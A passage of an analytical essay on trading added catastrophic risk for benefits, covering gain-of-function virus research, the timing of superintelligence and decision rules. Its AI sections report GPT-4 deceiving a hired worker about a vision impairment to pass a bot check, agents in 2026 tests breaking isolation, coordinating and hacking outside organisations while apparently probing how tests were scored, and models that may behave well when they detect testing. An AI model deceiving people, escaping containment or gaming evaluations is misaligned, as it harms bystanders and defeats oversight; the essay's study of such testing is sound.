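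These checks are much less useful if everyone starts from the same assumptions. Two teams at Los Alamos that both assumed lithium-7 was inert would probably both have predicted a yield of about 6 megatons.

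## Estimating what the risk buys

The reduction in scenario B's risk from 50% to 47% was an assumption in the worked example. In a real case, the estimated reduction deserves as much scrutiny as the added risk. People who want to go ahead have a motive to exaggerate the benefit, and anyone who picks the best-looking of many options will tend to have overestimated its benefit.

The estimate should start with what would happen without the action, since somebody else might make the same cut in B anyway. A safer action might also achieve most of it. And many risky actions only produce knowledge, which protects nobody until someone acts on it. Any of these can use up most of the margin:

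| Change to the worked example | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.93% |
| 50% chance that someone else would make the same cut anyway | 0.46% |
| 40% chance that anyone acts on the findings | 0.37% |
| A safe alternative would cut the risk in B to 48% | 0.31% |
| All of these changes together | 0.06% |

If there is a safe alternative, the risky action should be compared with that alternative rather than with doing nothing. The alternative raises the chance of survival from 80% to 80.5%, and the risky action adds only another quarter of a percentage point. That gain barely justifies an added risk of 0.3%. With all the changes together, the added risk is about five times what the action can justify.

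### Making viruses more transmissible

Virologists have argued for more than a decade about a trade of this kind in gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. In 2012, groups led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin published experiments with H5N1 bird flu, which has killed up to 60% of the people known to have caught it but rarely passes from person to person. They produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. The groups hoped to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic, so that governments could prepare, but a modified virus could escape and start one.

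In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for such work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) supported the pause and estimated the risk, starting from accidents in American laboratories at biosafety level 3 (BSL-3), the second-highest level of containment. Staff there had caught four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. In simple models, the chance that one infected worker would start an uncontrolled outbreak was between 5% and 60%. Multiplying the two gives a chance of 0.01% to 0.1% that one laboratory, working for one year, would cause a pandemic.

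Past flu pandemics infected 24–38% of the world's population, and Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the escaped strain would kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. They calculated between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. (They print the toll of the mildest pandemic as 2 million, but their inputs give about 17 million, which is also the figure needed to get 2,000 expected deaths.) Even their worst case, 1.4 billion deaths, falls short of a catastrophe as defined here.

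They called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons it could be too high or too low. Most of this work takes place in laboratories with more protection than BSL-3 requires, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. On the other hand, the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other safety levels, which makes the BSL-3 infection rate look lower than it was, and some countries have looser standards than the United States.

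Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, replied in January 2015 with a figure for his own laboratory of less than one escape every 33 billion years. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis from 2016, quotes the observation that both sides had started from the same data. For a fairer comparison, take the second estimate that Lipsitch and Inglesby gave, based on infections per hour worked at a US government institute. It puts the risk at 0.05% to 0.6% per full-time worker per year, about two billion times Fouchier's figure per worker. The gap comes from these steps:

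| Where the lower estimate departs from the higher one | Factor |
|---|---|
| Infections before special precautions: under 1 in 70,000 per worker-year, instead of 1 in 100 | 700 |
| Airtight cabinets, extra training and working in pairs | 10 |
| Vaccination makes staff less likely to catch the virus | 3 |
| Antiviral drugs after a suspected exposure | 5 |
| Vaccinated and treated staff give off less virus | 100 |
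| Quarantine after a suspected exposure | 100 |
| The virus spreads less well between people than a pandemic strain | 2 |

The first factor rests on the absence of viruses among the recorded infections. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, pointed out that an absence of cases only sets an upper limit on the rate. As with the engineer's 3,000 trials, zero infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.15%, close to the 0.2% they had started with. They also objected that the 70,000 worker-years behind Fouchier's figure count everyone with permission to enter a laboratory, however rarely they went in. They called the factor of 10 and the quarantine factor of 100 unsupported by data, and thought that vaccines and drugs would cut infectiousness by a factor of perhaps 5 to 8 rather than 100.

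More seriously, Fouchier multiplies these factors as if each precaution worked or failed on its own. Antivirals and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. If one exposure in ten goes unnoticed, the two measures together can't reduce the risk more than tenfold, but the table gives them a combined factor of 500. Exposures do go unnoticed. Lipsitch and Inglesby describe three incidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014 in which staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they wrongly thought it was safe, so the people who received it had no reason to take precautions.

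Lipsitch and Inglesby also cited Ord and colleagues' point about flawed arguments, which applies to Fouchier's estimate. Suppose there is a 1% chance that his argument is seriously wrong, and that in that case the risk is 0.05% per worker per year, the low end of his critics' range. His ten workers would then cause a pandemic about once every 20,000 years, more than a million times as often as he calculated.

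The higher estimate could still be wrong. Fouchier's staff handled the virus only inside airtight boxes, which ordinary BSL-3 laboratories don't require, and his critics agreed that a proper assessment should give some credit for that. But his figure of 33 billion years is not believable, and his own research was at stake, as he openly declared.

### What the experiments bought

Fouchier made a better argument about the benefits of the research. Flu pandemics have arisen naturally about once every 30 years over the last century, so the next one is far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. Useful research could therefore reduce a large baseline risk.

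The top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is a 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. The world can expect about one natural pandemic in the next 30 years. If an escaped virus would be as bad as a natural one, a year of experiments in one laboratory would offset its risk by cutting the expected harm from natural pandemics over that period by 0.1%. That seems like a small reduction, although a deadlier escaped virus would require a larger one. So even people who accept the high estimate of the risk have to consider what the experiments achieve.

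Casadevall, Howard and Imperiale (2014), in *Reply to “Can limited scientific value of potential pandemic pathogen experiments justify the risks?”*, argued that the experiments had given unequivocal evidence of a danger that some experts doubted, and that humanity could use it to prepare better vaccines, treatments and surveillance. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered in 2014 that responsible governments should already have been planning for an H5N1 pandemic, and that some were stockpiling vaccine before the experiments. They saw no effect of the results on those preparations.

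The one clear case of people acting on the findings comes from CDC experts, who reported sending teams to Cambodia because virus samples from there carried mutations that the ferret experiments had identified. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that nobody knows whether this was a good use of the teams, because there is no tested way to predict which strains will cause a pandemic. One mutation that experts treat as a warning sign was missing from the strain that caused the 2009 pandemic, which killed at least 100,000 people, so anyone relying on that mutation could have missed the strain.

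They also noticed that one of Fouchier's reassurances undermined the benefit. He argued that viruses adapted to ferrets are probably less dangerous to people. Suppose only a quarter of the modified strains would be dangerous to humans, and researchers can't tell which. The risk then falls to a quarter, but at least three out of four warnings based on the experiments would also be about the wrong strains. Fouchier answered that researchers can learn general principles from ferrets, as they do from mice in immunology, as long as they validate the results before applying them to people. This is a fairly good defence of the experiments as basic science, but their most immediate promised benefit was help in spotting dangerous strains.

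### Whether safer research would have done

Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, drew on the Nuremberg Code, the post-war statement of research ethics. It permits experiments that endanger human life only if the benefits offset the risks and can't be achieved by safer means. Lipsitch and Inglesby applied this by comparing a risky experiment with spending the same money on other flu research, vaccines or surveillance. The experiment should get credit only for the benefits it adds beyond those alternatives. The possibility of unforeseeable discoveries doesn't strengthen the case for the experiment, because the safer research might produce some too.

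Casadevall and colleagues objected that this isn't zero-sum, since public concern about pandemic flu might bring in enough money for both. That is a fair point about budgets, but it doesn't settle whether the risk is worth taking, because the extra money could also go to safer work.

The US government hired a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) presents the results. Gryphon compared the risks of modified viruses with those of natural ones, and the benefits of modifying viruses with those of other methods. It found that the most dangerous product of such research would be a flu virus that spread as easily as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of those infected. Such a virus would pose a greater pandemic risk than any natural strain yet identified.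 For bird flu, Gryphon found that greater transmissibility was the only change that raised the risk.

The alternatives varied widely in safety. Computer modelling has no risk of infection, and studies of isolated viral components carry at most a chemical hazard, but many of the other options still use live natural or weakened viruses. For coronaviruses, Gryphon judged some gain-of-function methods critical for creating animal models that mimic human disease, and for developing new drugs and getting regulators to approve them. For other goals, such as understanding how these viruses jump between species, the risky methods offered unique benefits, but alternatives were also available. So safer methods yield the same knowledge as some of the risky experiments, but not all of them.

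Gryphon also found that the argument over accidents had left out the risk of theft. If a thief secretly infected a member of the public, an outbreak would be much more likely than if a worker were infected, because employers monitor their workers' health. Theft would add as much risk as accidents if it led to such an infection only once every 50 to 200 years.

The government asked Gryphon for the absolute risk, but Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, explain that missing data forced the firm to give only relative risks. Human error dominated the results. For example, a person was about 30 times as likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm as the exhaust fan was to fail. Yet almost nobody had measured how often laboratory staff make mistakes, so Gryphon borrowed error rates mainly from aerospace and nuclear power. *Existential Risk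 and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* nevertheless credits Gryphon's report with an annual probability of 0.002% to 0.1% that an accident in the United States would cause a pandemic. That range deserves little confidence, given the data problems Ritterson and Casagrande describe.

A relative risk can't be used in the break-even formula. It can show that one experiment is ten times as dangerous as another, but not whether either is worth doing. Ritterson and Casagrande say that the lack of absolute numbers left open how much risk was acceptable and distracted from the policy debate.

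The US government's biosecurity advisory board (NSABB 2016) used Gryphon's report to decide which experiments were of concern and what might replace them. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) resumed funding that December, with a special review for the riskiest proposals. One condition for approval was that no safer method would be equally effective. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a stricter policy was ready.

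GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that HHS does not always share key information about its reviews with the public. HHS tells others in government how many higher-risk projects there are, what dangers they pose and what precautions are taken, but it does not share this more widely. This makes it difficult for outsiders to judge how well the reviews worked, including whether the reviewers looked hard for a safer method.

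### Testing AI models for dangerous abilities

AI developers face a similar choice. To find out whether a model could escape human control, testers may have to let it attempt some of the steps. Early in 2023 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, did this with GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. Barnes, whose team ran the tests, describes them in *Crash Testing GPT-4*. The testers gave the model tasks that a self-sustaining AI would need to do, such as setting up a copy of itself on a server, and watched how it failed. A person did its web browsing for it. In one test, GPT-4 told a hired worker that it had a vision impairment and got the worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. ARC concluded that the model could not yet survive and copy itself unaided.

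Critics asked why anyone would encourage a model to do such things. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, replied that the tests were much less likely to lead to an AI takeover than the planned release of GPT-4, and that training its successor would be riskier still. He thought the larger danger was that companies would underestimate their models and accidentally cause a disaster. He suspected that careful management could keep the risk from testing to a tiny fraction of the risk from release.

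Another defender of the tests estimated that AI had about an 80% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He thought the chance of an ARC test causing one was far below 1%, while the chance of ARC's testing preventing one, by giving early warning, was above 1%. If he was right, the tests were worth running even if none of the catastrophes they might cause would have happened otherwise.

One critic accepted that GPT-4 was harmless but objected to the precedent. The critic argued that the same test on a much more capable model might itself cause a disaster, because a supervisor might not recognise which of the model's messages were dangerous, and that ARC should have used a computer with no connection to the outside world. A defender of the test answered that employees and customers had already been using GPT-4 with far less supervision, that OpenAI was about to release it anyway, and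 that the practical alternative was no such testing.

That answer is convincing for GPT-4, but a test can be safer than the release and still not be worth running. In a made-up example, releasing a dangerous model would carry a 10% chance of catastrophe. A live test has a 70% chance of revealing the danger, and if it does, there is an 80% chance that the company holds the model back. The test then prevents the release 56% of the time, so it is worth running only if its own chance of causing the catastrophe is below about 5.9%. A test with a 7% risk would not be worth running, even though it is safer than the release.

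If a simulated test with no risk would reveal the danger 60% of the time, the limit for the live test drops to about 0.8%. If the company would release the model whatever the result, the live test isn't worth any risk. If Christiano was right that testing could be made vastly safer than release, the live test's risk would still be well below the limit in the first two cases.

Barnes acknowledged that some tests make models more dangerous, for instance by training them to seek power. She was less worried when others were already doing equally risky things with the same models. But she expected that ARC might sometimes be the main group training models for bad behaviour, and she suggested harmless substitutes for those cases. For example, researchers who want to know whether safety training removes a model's hidden plans to deceive people could train the model to make snide comments in its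 hidden reasoning, then see whether safety training removes those. She also said that ARC was setting up an oversight board, to which her team would have to justify its experiments in advance.

A substitute like this could show whether safety training affects hidden behaviour, but it can't show whether a model can break into a computer. As with the coronavirus experiments, how much researchers lose by using a substitute depends on the question they want to answer.

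### The test incidents of 2026

By 2026 the models were far more capable, and some tests had done real damage. In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, which grew out of Barnes's team at ARC, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in four days earlier.

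Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, AI agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

These events show that testing can cause harm, including to organisations that had nothing to do with the test. The harm was nowhere near a catastrophe, so the events don't refute Christiano's claim that testing is much less likely than release to lead to a takeover. They also aren't enough to calculate an accident rate for testing, which would require knowing how many tests went as planned.

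They weaken the 2023 defence in another way, because it relied partly on a researcher who watched each step and could intervene. Nobody can supervise 1,200 agents like that, and OpenAI took a week to find out what its agents had done. The critic who worried about precedent was right that a practice that was safe with GPT-4 would become riskier with stronger models, though the 2026 testers were not simply repeating ARC's procedure on a larger scale.

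People also learned from the incidents, and at least some of them acted on what they learned. OpenAI, for one, paused part of its training. The lesson was valuable if it led companies to fix problems that would have done more harm later. But they could have learned part of it at much less risk. Anthropic's tests were misconfigured, the sort of human error that Gryphon found to be the main source of laboratory risk, and CDC staff in 2014 had likewise trusted a barrier that wasn't there. Engineers can use a simple program to check whether a test environment is sealed before they put a capable model inside it.

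The behaviour of hundreds of agents acting together is harder to study cheaply. A fully simulated network would protect outsiders and is probably the best substitute available. But Barnes raised the concern in 2023 that a model might detect that it is being tested and behave well until it is in the real world. The simulation could then miss the behaviour that matters. This is a reason to make simulations more realistic, and it may justify some live tests, but only for questions that can't be answered in simulation.

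AISI's result is useful for planning because it includes the number of runs. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. If the runs were independent, the true rate was probably between 4% and 15%. At 8%, there would be a 99% chance of at least one unsanctioned action in 50 similar runs, so testers should expect such actions and rely on containment to make them harmless. But 122 runs are too few to rule out rare behaviour, since showing that a behaviour occurs in fewer than one in a thousand runs would take about 3,000 runs without it.

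## Comparing the trade with waiting

Someone who could act today can usually wait and act later instead. Suppose that two years of safety work would cut the added risk in the worked example from 0.3% to 0.1%. If the action were just as useful two years later, the total risk would be 19.33% instead of 19.49%. But the disaster it is meant to prevent might happen during the delay. With these numbers, waiting is better unless the delay removes more than about a fifth of the action's benefit.

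### Risks that accumulate and risks taken once

A world with nuclear weapons faces some chance of nuclear war every year. Risks that accumulate like this are usually called state risks. Other risks, usually called transition risks, come from a single step, such as switching on a new machine, and end once the step has succeeded. Trammell and Aschenbrenner analyse the two separately. A state risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 9.5% over a century, almost as much as a one-off risk of 10%.

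Waiting exposes people to more of the accumulating risk but gives them time to reduce the one-off risk. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) mentions a minimal model of this choice that Binder published in 2021. In that model, success permanently ends the accumulating risk, failure is a catastrophe, and the only aim is to avoid catastrophe.

Let h be the background risk per year, and let p be the one-off risk, which falls over time as safety work advances. If people act after t years, the chance that humanity gets through is

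e^(−ht) × (1 − p)

The first factor is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance that the action then succeeds. Another year of waiting gains whatever p falls by in that year. It costs h × (1 − p), because a background disaster only makes a difference in worlds where the action would have succeeded. So people should wait as long as

yearly fall in p > h × (1 − p)

and act when the two sides are equal.

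Suppose a one-off risk starts at 10% and halves every five years, while the background risk is 0.1% a year. In the first year of waiting, the one-off risk falls by about 1.3 percentage points, and the background risk adds 0.09 points. The yearly fall then shrinks, and after about 19 years it equals the background risk added each year.

| Wait | One-off risk at that point | Risk during the wait | Chance of getting through |
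|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% | 90.0% |
| 10 years | 2.5% | 1.0% | 96.5% |
| 19 years | 0.7% | 1.9% | 97.4% |
| 30 years | 0.2% | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| 100 years | almost 0% | 9.5% | 90.5% |

Acting immediately or waiting a century would be a serious mistake here, but the exact date matters much less. Acting after 15 or 25 years is less than 0.2 percentage points worse than acting on the best date.

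The best length of time to wait depends heavily on the background risk. At 20% per century, the baseline in the worked example, it is about 13 years. At 1% a year it is about three years, and above roughly 1.5% a year it is better to act immediately. People in danger therefore have a reason to hurry. A government that sees a 1% yearly chance of being destroyed in a war, and cares only about its own survival, would act when the one-off risk was still 6.7%. Humanity as a whole, facing 0.1% a year, should wait until the one-off risk fell to 0.7%.

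The one-off risk also won't fall unless people use the time for safety work, and without that work, waiting only adds danger. If the risk falls by just 1% of its value each year, the best wait is about ten years, but it raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by only 0.05 percentage points.

Success might also leave some of the background risk in place, which would make delay less harmful. If success only halved the background risk, and the aim was to maximize humanity's expected survival time, the best delay in the example would be 24 years.

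### Counting only the people alive today

Bostrom asks when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, if only the interests of existing people count. On this view, waiting is also risky, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. He compares the decision to that of a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

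His first model compares launching now with never launching. Without superintelligence, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes, they would face the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds for the rest of their lives, which gives about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. The limit depends mostly on the 1,400 years. If successful AI added only 20 years, it would be 33%.

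Launching now may be better than never launching but worse than launching later, so Bostrom's next model lets the risk fall over time. Its structure is close to Binder's, but the background risk is now an individual's yearly chance of dying, which is 2.5% for someone with 40 years left. This is 25 times the background risk in the example above. With a one-off risk of 10% that halves every five years, the best wait drops from 19 years to zero. Launching immediately gives people alive today an average of 1,260 years of life. If they waited 19 years, 38% of them would die first, and the average would be about 880. But the wait would raise humanity's chance of survival from 90% to 97.4%.

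At higher starting risks, people alive today also do better by waiting. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by 10% of its value each year. Launching immediately gives them an average of 700 years of life. Waiting a little over nine years lowers the risk to 19% and raises the average to about 910 years, even though about a fifth of them die during the wait.

Bostrom then adds discounting, which gives less weight to years of life that lie further in the future. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. This alone lowers the 97% limit to about 44%. It also lengthens many of the waits, as figures from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show:

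| Risk if launched now | Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait, no discounting | Best wait, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | none | none |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 1% | none | 29 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 76 years |
| 80% | 10% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |

A short wait is enough when safety work is very fast. If it is very slow and people do not discount the future, waiting often achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime. Discounting makes people more patient because it reduces the value of the longer life that would follow a successful launch, but barely reduces the importance of the danger of dying soon. However, if that life would also be much better, discounting can make people less patient because they want the better life to start sooner.

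In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety work goes fastest after developers have built the system but before they release it, because researchers can then study the system itself. A pause of a few months at that stage can be worth more than a longer one earlier. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When he adds safety tests to the model, the best plan is to launch sooner if the tests go well and later if they go badly, rather than on a fixed date. The basic version assumes that a finished but unreleased system is harmless, which is hard to accept after the test incidents of 2026.

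### How far the conclusion reaches

Bostrom says that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. Nobody controls when superintelligence arrives, and trying to force a pause might backfire. Development could move to less careful countries or into military programmes, or a temporary pause could become a permanent ban. He also says that some of his assumptions could fail. For example, if effective anti-ageing treatments arrived without superintelligence, people could wait much longer. Such treatments are a form of the safe alternative discussed in the previous section, and some readers complained that he never estimates how likely they are. If they had a good chance of arriving in the next few decades, the 40-year figure for life without superintelligence would be too low.

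The largest omission is future generations. Bostrom set out to analyse their interests too, but left that for later work. He notes that his 2003 paper showed that very long delays could be justified if they made humanity's survival more likely. Giving future people even a modest weight changes the result. In the case where a 50% risk falls by 10% a year, people alive today could wait almost 20 years instead of nine if they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. The risk at launch would then be about 6% instead of 19%.

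One reader illustrated the same problem with two deals. In the first, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies, and otherwise everyone lives for 1,400 years. In the second, 97% of people die for certain and the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Life expectancy is the same in both, and Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can stand for the expected share of people killed. Almost everyone would find the second deal monstrous, yet the first seems worse because it would probably leave nobody to continue humanity.

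Bostrom replied that his first model was meant to show only that launching the system raises life expectancy at risks up to 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that some people object to the second deal because its outcomes are so unequal. The reply about inequality is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why a probable extinction would be better. The moral difference also seems small if the people launching the system expect it to kill everyone.

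An average also does not show who gains and who loses. Old, sick and poor people have more reason to want an early launch than young, comfortable people. With a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about four months for someone with 10 years left to live and almost 13 years for someone with 60. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would usually favour launching sooner.

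That argument assumes they would receive the benefits. Suppose instead that only one person in ten gets the 1,400 years and everyone else still has 40. Average life expectancy after a successful launch is then 176 years, so launching raises the average at any risk below 77%. But any risk lowers life expectancy for the nine people in ten who don't benefit. Bostrom acknowledges that some countries and people might benefit much more than others, but leaves the question out of his paper.

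The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that people want more than a long and pleasant life. He thinks an average person would consider even a 1% chance of everyone being killed in 2030 far too high a risk to accept in order to live to 1,000. He may well be right, though this is his guess and not a survey result. In Bostrom's first model, someone who refuses a 1% risk must regard 1,400 years of life as at most about 1% better than 40. Such a person probably also cares about their children, or about humanity continuing, which the model leaves out.

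Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and that the paper's narrow focus lets Bostrom disown the conclusion whenever someone finds it reckless. He worries that people with power over AI will take the paper as encouragement anyway. That criticism is about what Bostrom chose to publish, and it could be fair even if every calculation is correct.

Replying to similar complaints from other critics, Bostrom said that he would not, all things considered, endorse counting only existing people, but that this view may be part of a better one and is therefore worth studying separately. On concern for family, the paper argues that love for grandchildren is a reason to wait and love for parents is a reason to hurry, and that the two roughly cancel out. Bostrom also argued that governments do far more for their present citizens than for people who might live thousands of years from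 now.

That last point is true, but caring less about future people is different from caring nothing about them, as critics told Bostrom. Governments already plan for nuclear waste that will be dangerous for centuries. Giving up a tenth of life expectancy is enough to double the wait, so his defence would require people's concern for the future to be very weak. His models are more useful for measuring the large losses that delay causes people alive today.

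### How quickly extra wealth loses value

People might also accept the risk for benefits other than longer life. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction is worth taking for faster economic growth. The figures here come from the working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023).

Suppose AI makes consumption (what people spend on goods and services) grow by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction, a figure Jones made up for illustration. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, judging by how much people pay to avoid risks of death, and average consumption is about $40,000 a year. A year of life is therefore worth roughly six years of consumption, so a 1% risk of losing one is equivalent to losing about 6% of a year's consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so it makes sense to start using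 the AI.

People should stop using the AI once growing wealth has made a year of life worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss from the 1% risk then equals the benefit of the growth. How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists describe with γ (gamma).

If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing however rich they already are. People should then use the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times as high, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, extra consumption loses value much faster, so they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, it is as bad from the beginning as losing 12% of consumption, and nobody should start.

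Jones also works out the largest one-off risk worth taking, compared with never using the AI and growing at 2% a year:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Even infinite wealth would not justify an 8% risk when γ is 2, because wellbeing then has an upper limit. If today's wellbeing is 6 on Jones's scale, the limit is 7, so infinite consumption would make life only a sixth better. Ordinary growth would provide half of that gain anyway.

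This limit does not apply to longer life. If AI also halved the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in the model, the acceptable risk when γ is 2 would rise from 4.9% to 29%. This helps explain why Bostrom's limits are so high, because his 1,400 years multiply life expectancy by 35. He assumes that extra years lose value, but only slowly. Applied to the first model without discounting, his medium setting would lower the 97% limit to about 93%. People who think extra years lose value as quickly as extra money does would accept far less risk.

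Jones warns that his calculation treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and that many people would disagree. Giving future generations more weight can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. It falls towards zero if AI brings only wealth, but can rise above 90% if AI also lengthens life, because all those future people would live longer too. In his simplest example, doubling every future lifespan justifies up to a 50% chance of extinction.

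But the alternative in that example is never having the longer lives. Jones says it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling, and to apply his calculation only then. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to include safety research during a pause. According to a correction in August 2025, a coding error had made the program return answers that were not the best available, and the corrected results favor a pause in some cases where the original results did not. If humanity might last for thousands of years, future generations would lose very little of the benefit of longer lives from a 19-year wait, and in the example of a 10% risk that halves every five years, the wait would remove more than nine-tenths of the one-off risk.

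## Choosing a decision rule

The calculations so far have mostly compared options by expected value. Many people feel that someone deciding for all of humanity should be more cautious than expected value implies. In the simplest version of the trade, though, extra caution doesn't change the answer.

### When the rule makes no difference

Suppose that the only possible outcomes are catastrophe and survival, and that everyone knows their probabilities. If catastrophe has a value of 0 and survival a value of 1, an option's expected value is its probability of survival. In the running example, that probability is 80% without the action and about 80.5% with it, so the action is better.

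The best-developed alternative to expected value is risk-weighted expected utility, a rule the philosopher Lara Buchak proposed in 2013. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, explains it with a birdwatcher choosing between two nature reserves. At the first she is certain to see 49 new species. At the second she will see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has, and she thinks the two are equally likely. She enjoys every new species as much as the last. The second reserve has the higher expected value, 50 species against 49, but it seems quite reasonable to prefer the certain 49.

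Buchak's rule permits this by giving extra weight to the worse outcomes. For three outcomes with values u₁ < u₂ < u₃ and probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the formula is

REU = u₁ + R(p₂ + p₃) × (u₂ − u₁) + R(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂)

The calculation starts with the value of the worst outcome, which is the least the person can get. It then adds each possible improvement, weighted by R(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. The function R expresses the person's attitude to risk. It is continuous and always increases with p, from R(0) = 0 to R(1) = 1. If R(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected value. If R(p) = p², the person is risk-averse. The birdwatcher's 50% chance of 100 species is then worth only 25, so she goes to the first reserve.

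When the only outcomes are catastrophe and survival, the formula reduces to R(probability of survival). Because R increases with that probability, the option with the better chance of survival scores higher, however risk-averse the person is. With R(p) = p², the action in the running example raises the score from 0.640 to 0.648. Risk aversion alone is therefore no reason to refuse a trade that lowers the total risk, since refusing also risks catastrophe.

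The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Here the worst outcome is catastrophe with or without the action, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either option, even if one carries a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe and the other a 20% chance. The same is true of a rule that the economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced in 1951. It scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes, which are the same for both options. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains that he meant the rule for cases in which the evidence is too sparse to assign any probabilities.

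The rules start to disagree when the action offers a benefit other than safety. Suppose the baseline risk is 20%, and an action adds a 0.3% risk without reducing any other, but makes life better for the survivors. Survival drops from 80% to 79.76%. Under expected value, the action is worth taking if it makes a surviving world about 0.3% better. For someone with R(p) = p², the improvement has to be about 0.6%.

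Maximin still ranks acting and not acting equally, since catastrophe was possible anyway. But if the baseline risk were zero, maximin would forbid the action whatever its benefits. It is hard to see why the verdict should depend so heavily on whether the baseline risk is zero or one in a trillion.

### Nuclear deterrence and unequal disasters

The rules also disagree when some disasters are worse than others. During the Cold War, philosophers argued over whether the United States should keep threatening nuclear retaliation against the Soviet Union. Keeping the weapons risked nuclear war. Giving them up might make war less likely, but it might also let the Soviet Union dominate the world. (Domination is not a catastrophe as defined here unless it permanently ruins humanity's prospects, and a nuclear war might not be one either. "Disaster" covers both in what follows.)

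The philosopher Gregory Kavka, in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, compared keeping a small nuclear arsenal with disarming unilaterally. He had argued since 1980 that deterrence meant a smaller risk of the worse disaster and disarmament a larger risk of the lesser one, and that neither expected value nor maximin could plausibly settle a choice like this. Some illustrative numbers show the difficulty:

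| Policy | Nuclear war | Domination | Either disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep deterrence | 5% | 3% | 8% |
| Disarm | 1% | 20% | 21% |

Disarming lowers the probability of war by four percentage points and raises the probability of domination by 17. It has the higher expected value if war is more than 17/4 = 4.25 times as bad as domination. Nobody has reliable figures for this ratio or for the probabilities, so people can make the calculation support either policy.

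Maximin can be applied without these figures, but it also ignores probabilities. In the table, war is possible under both policies, so maximin ranks them equally. If disarmament made war impossible, maximin would require disarmament, even if domination were then certain and the chance of war under deterrence were one in a million. Buchak's rule doesn't help much either. With R(p) = p², the ratio at which disarmament becomes better drops only from 4.25 to about 3.9, because a risk-averse person gives extra weight to both disasters.

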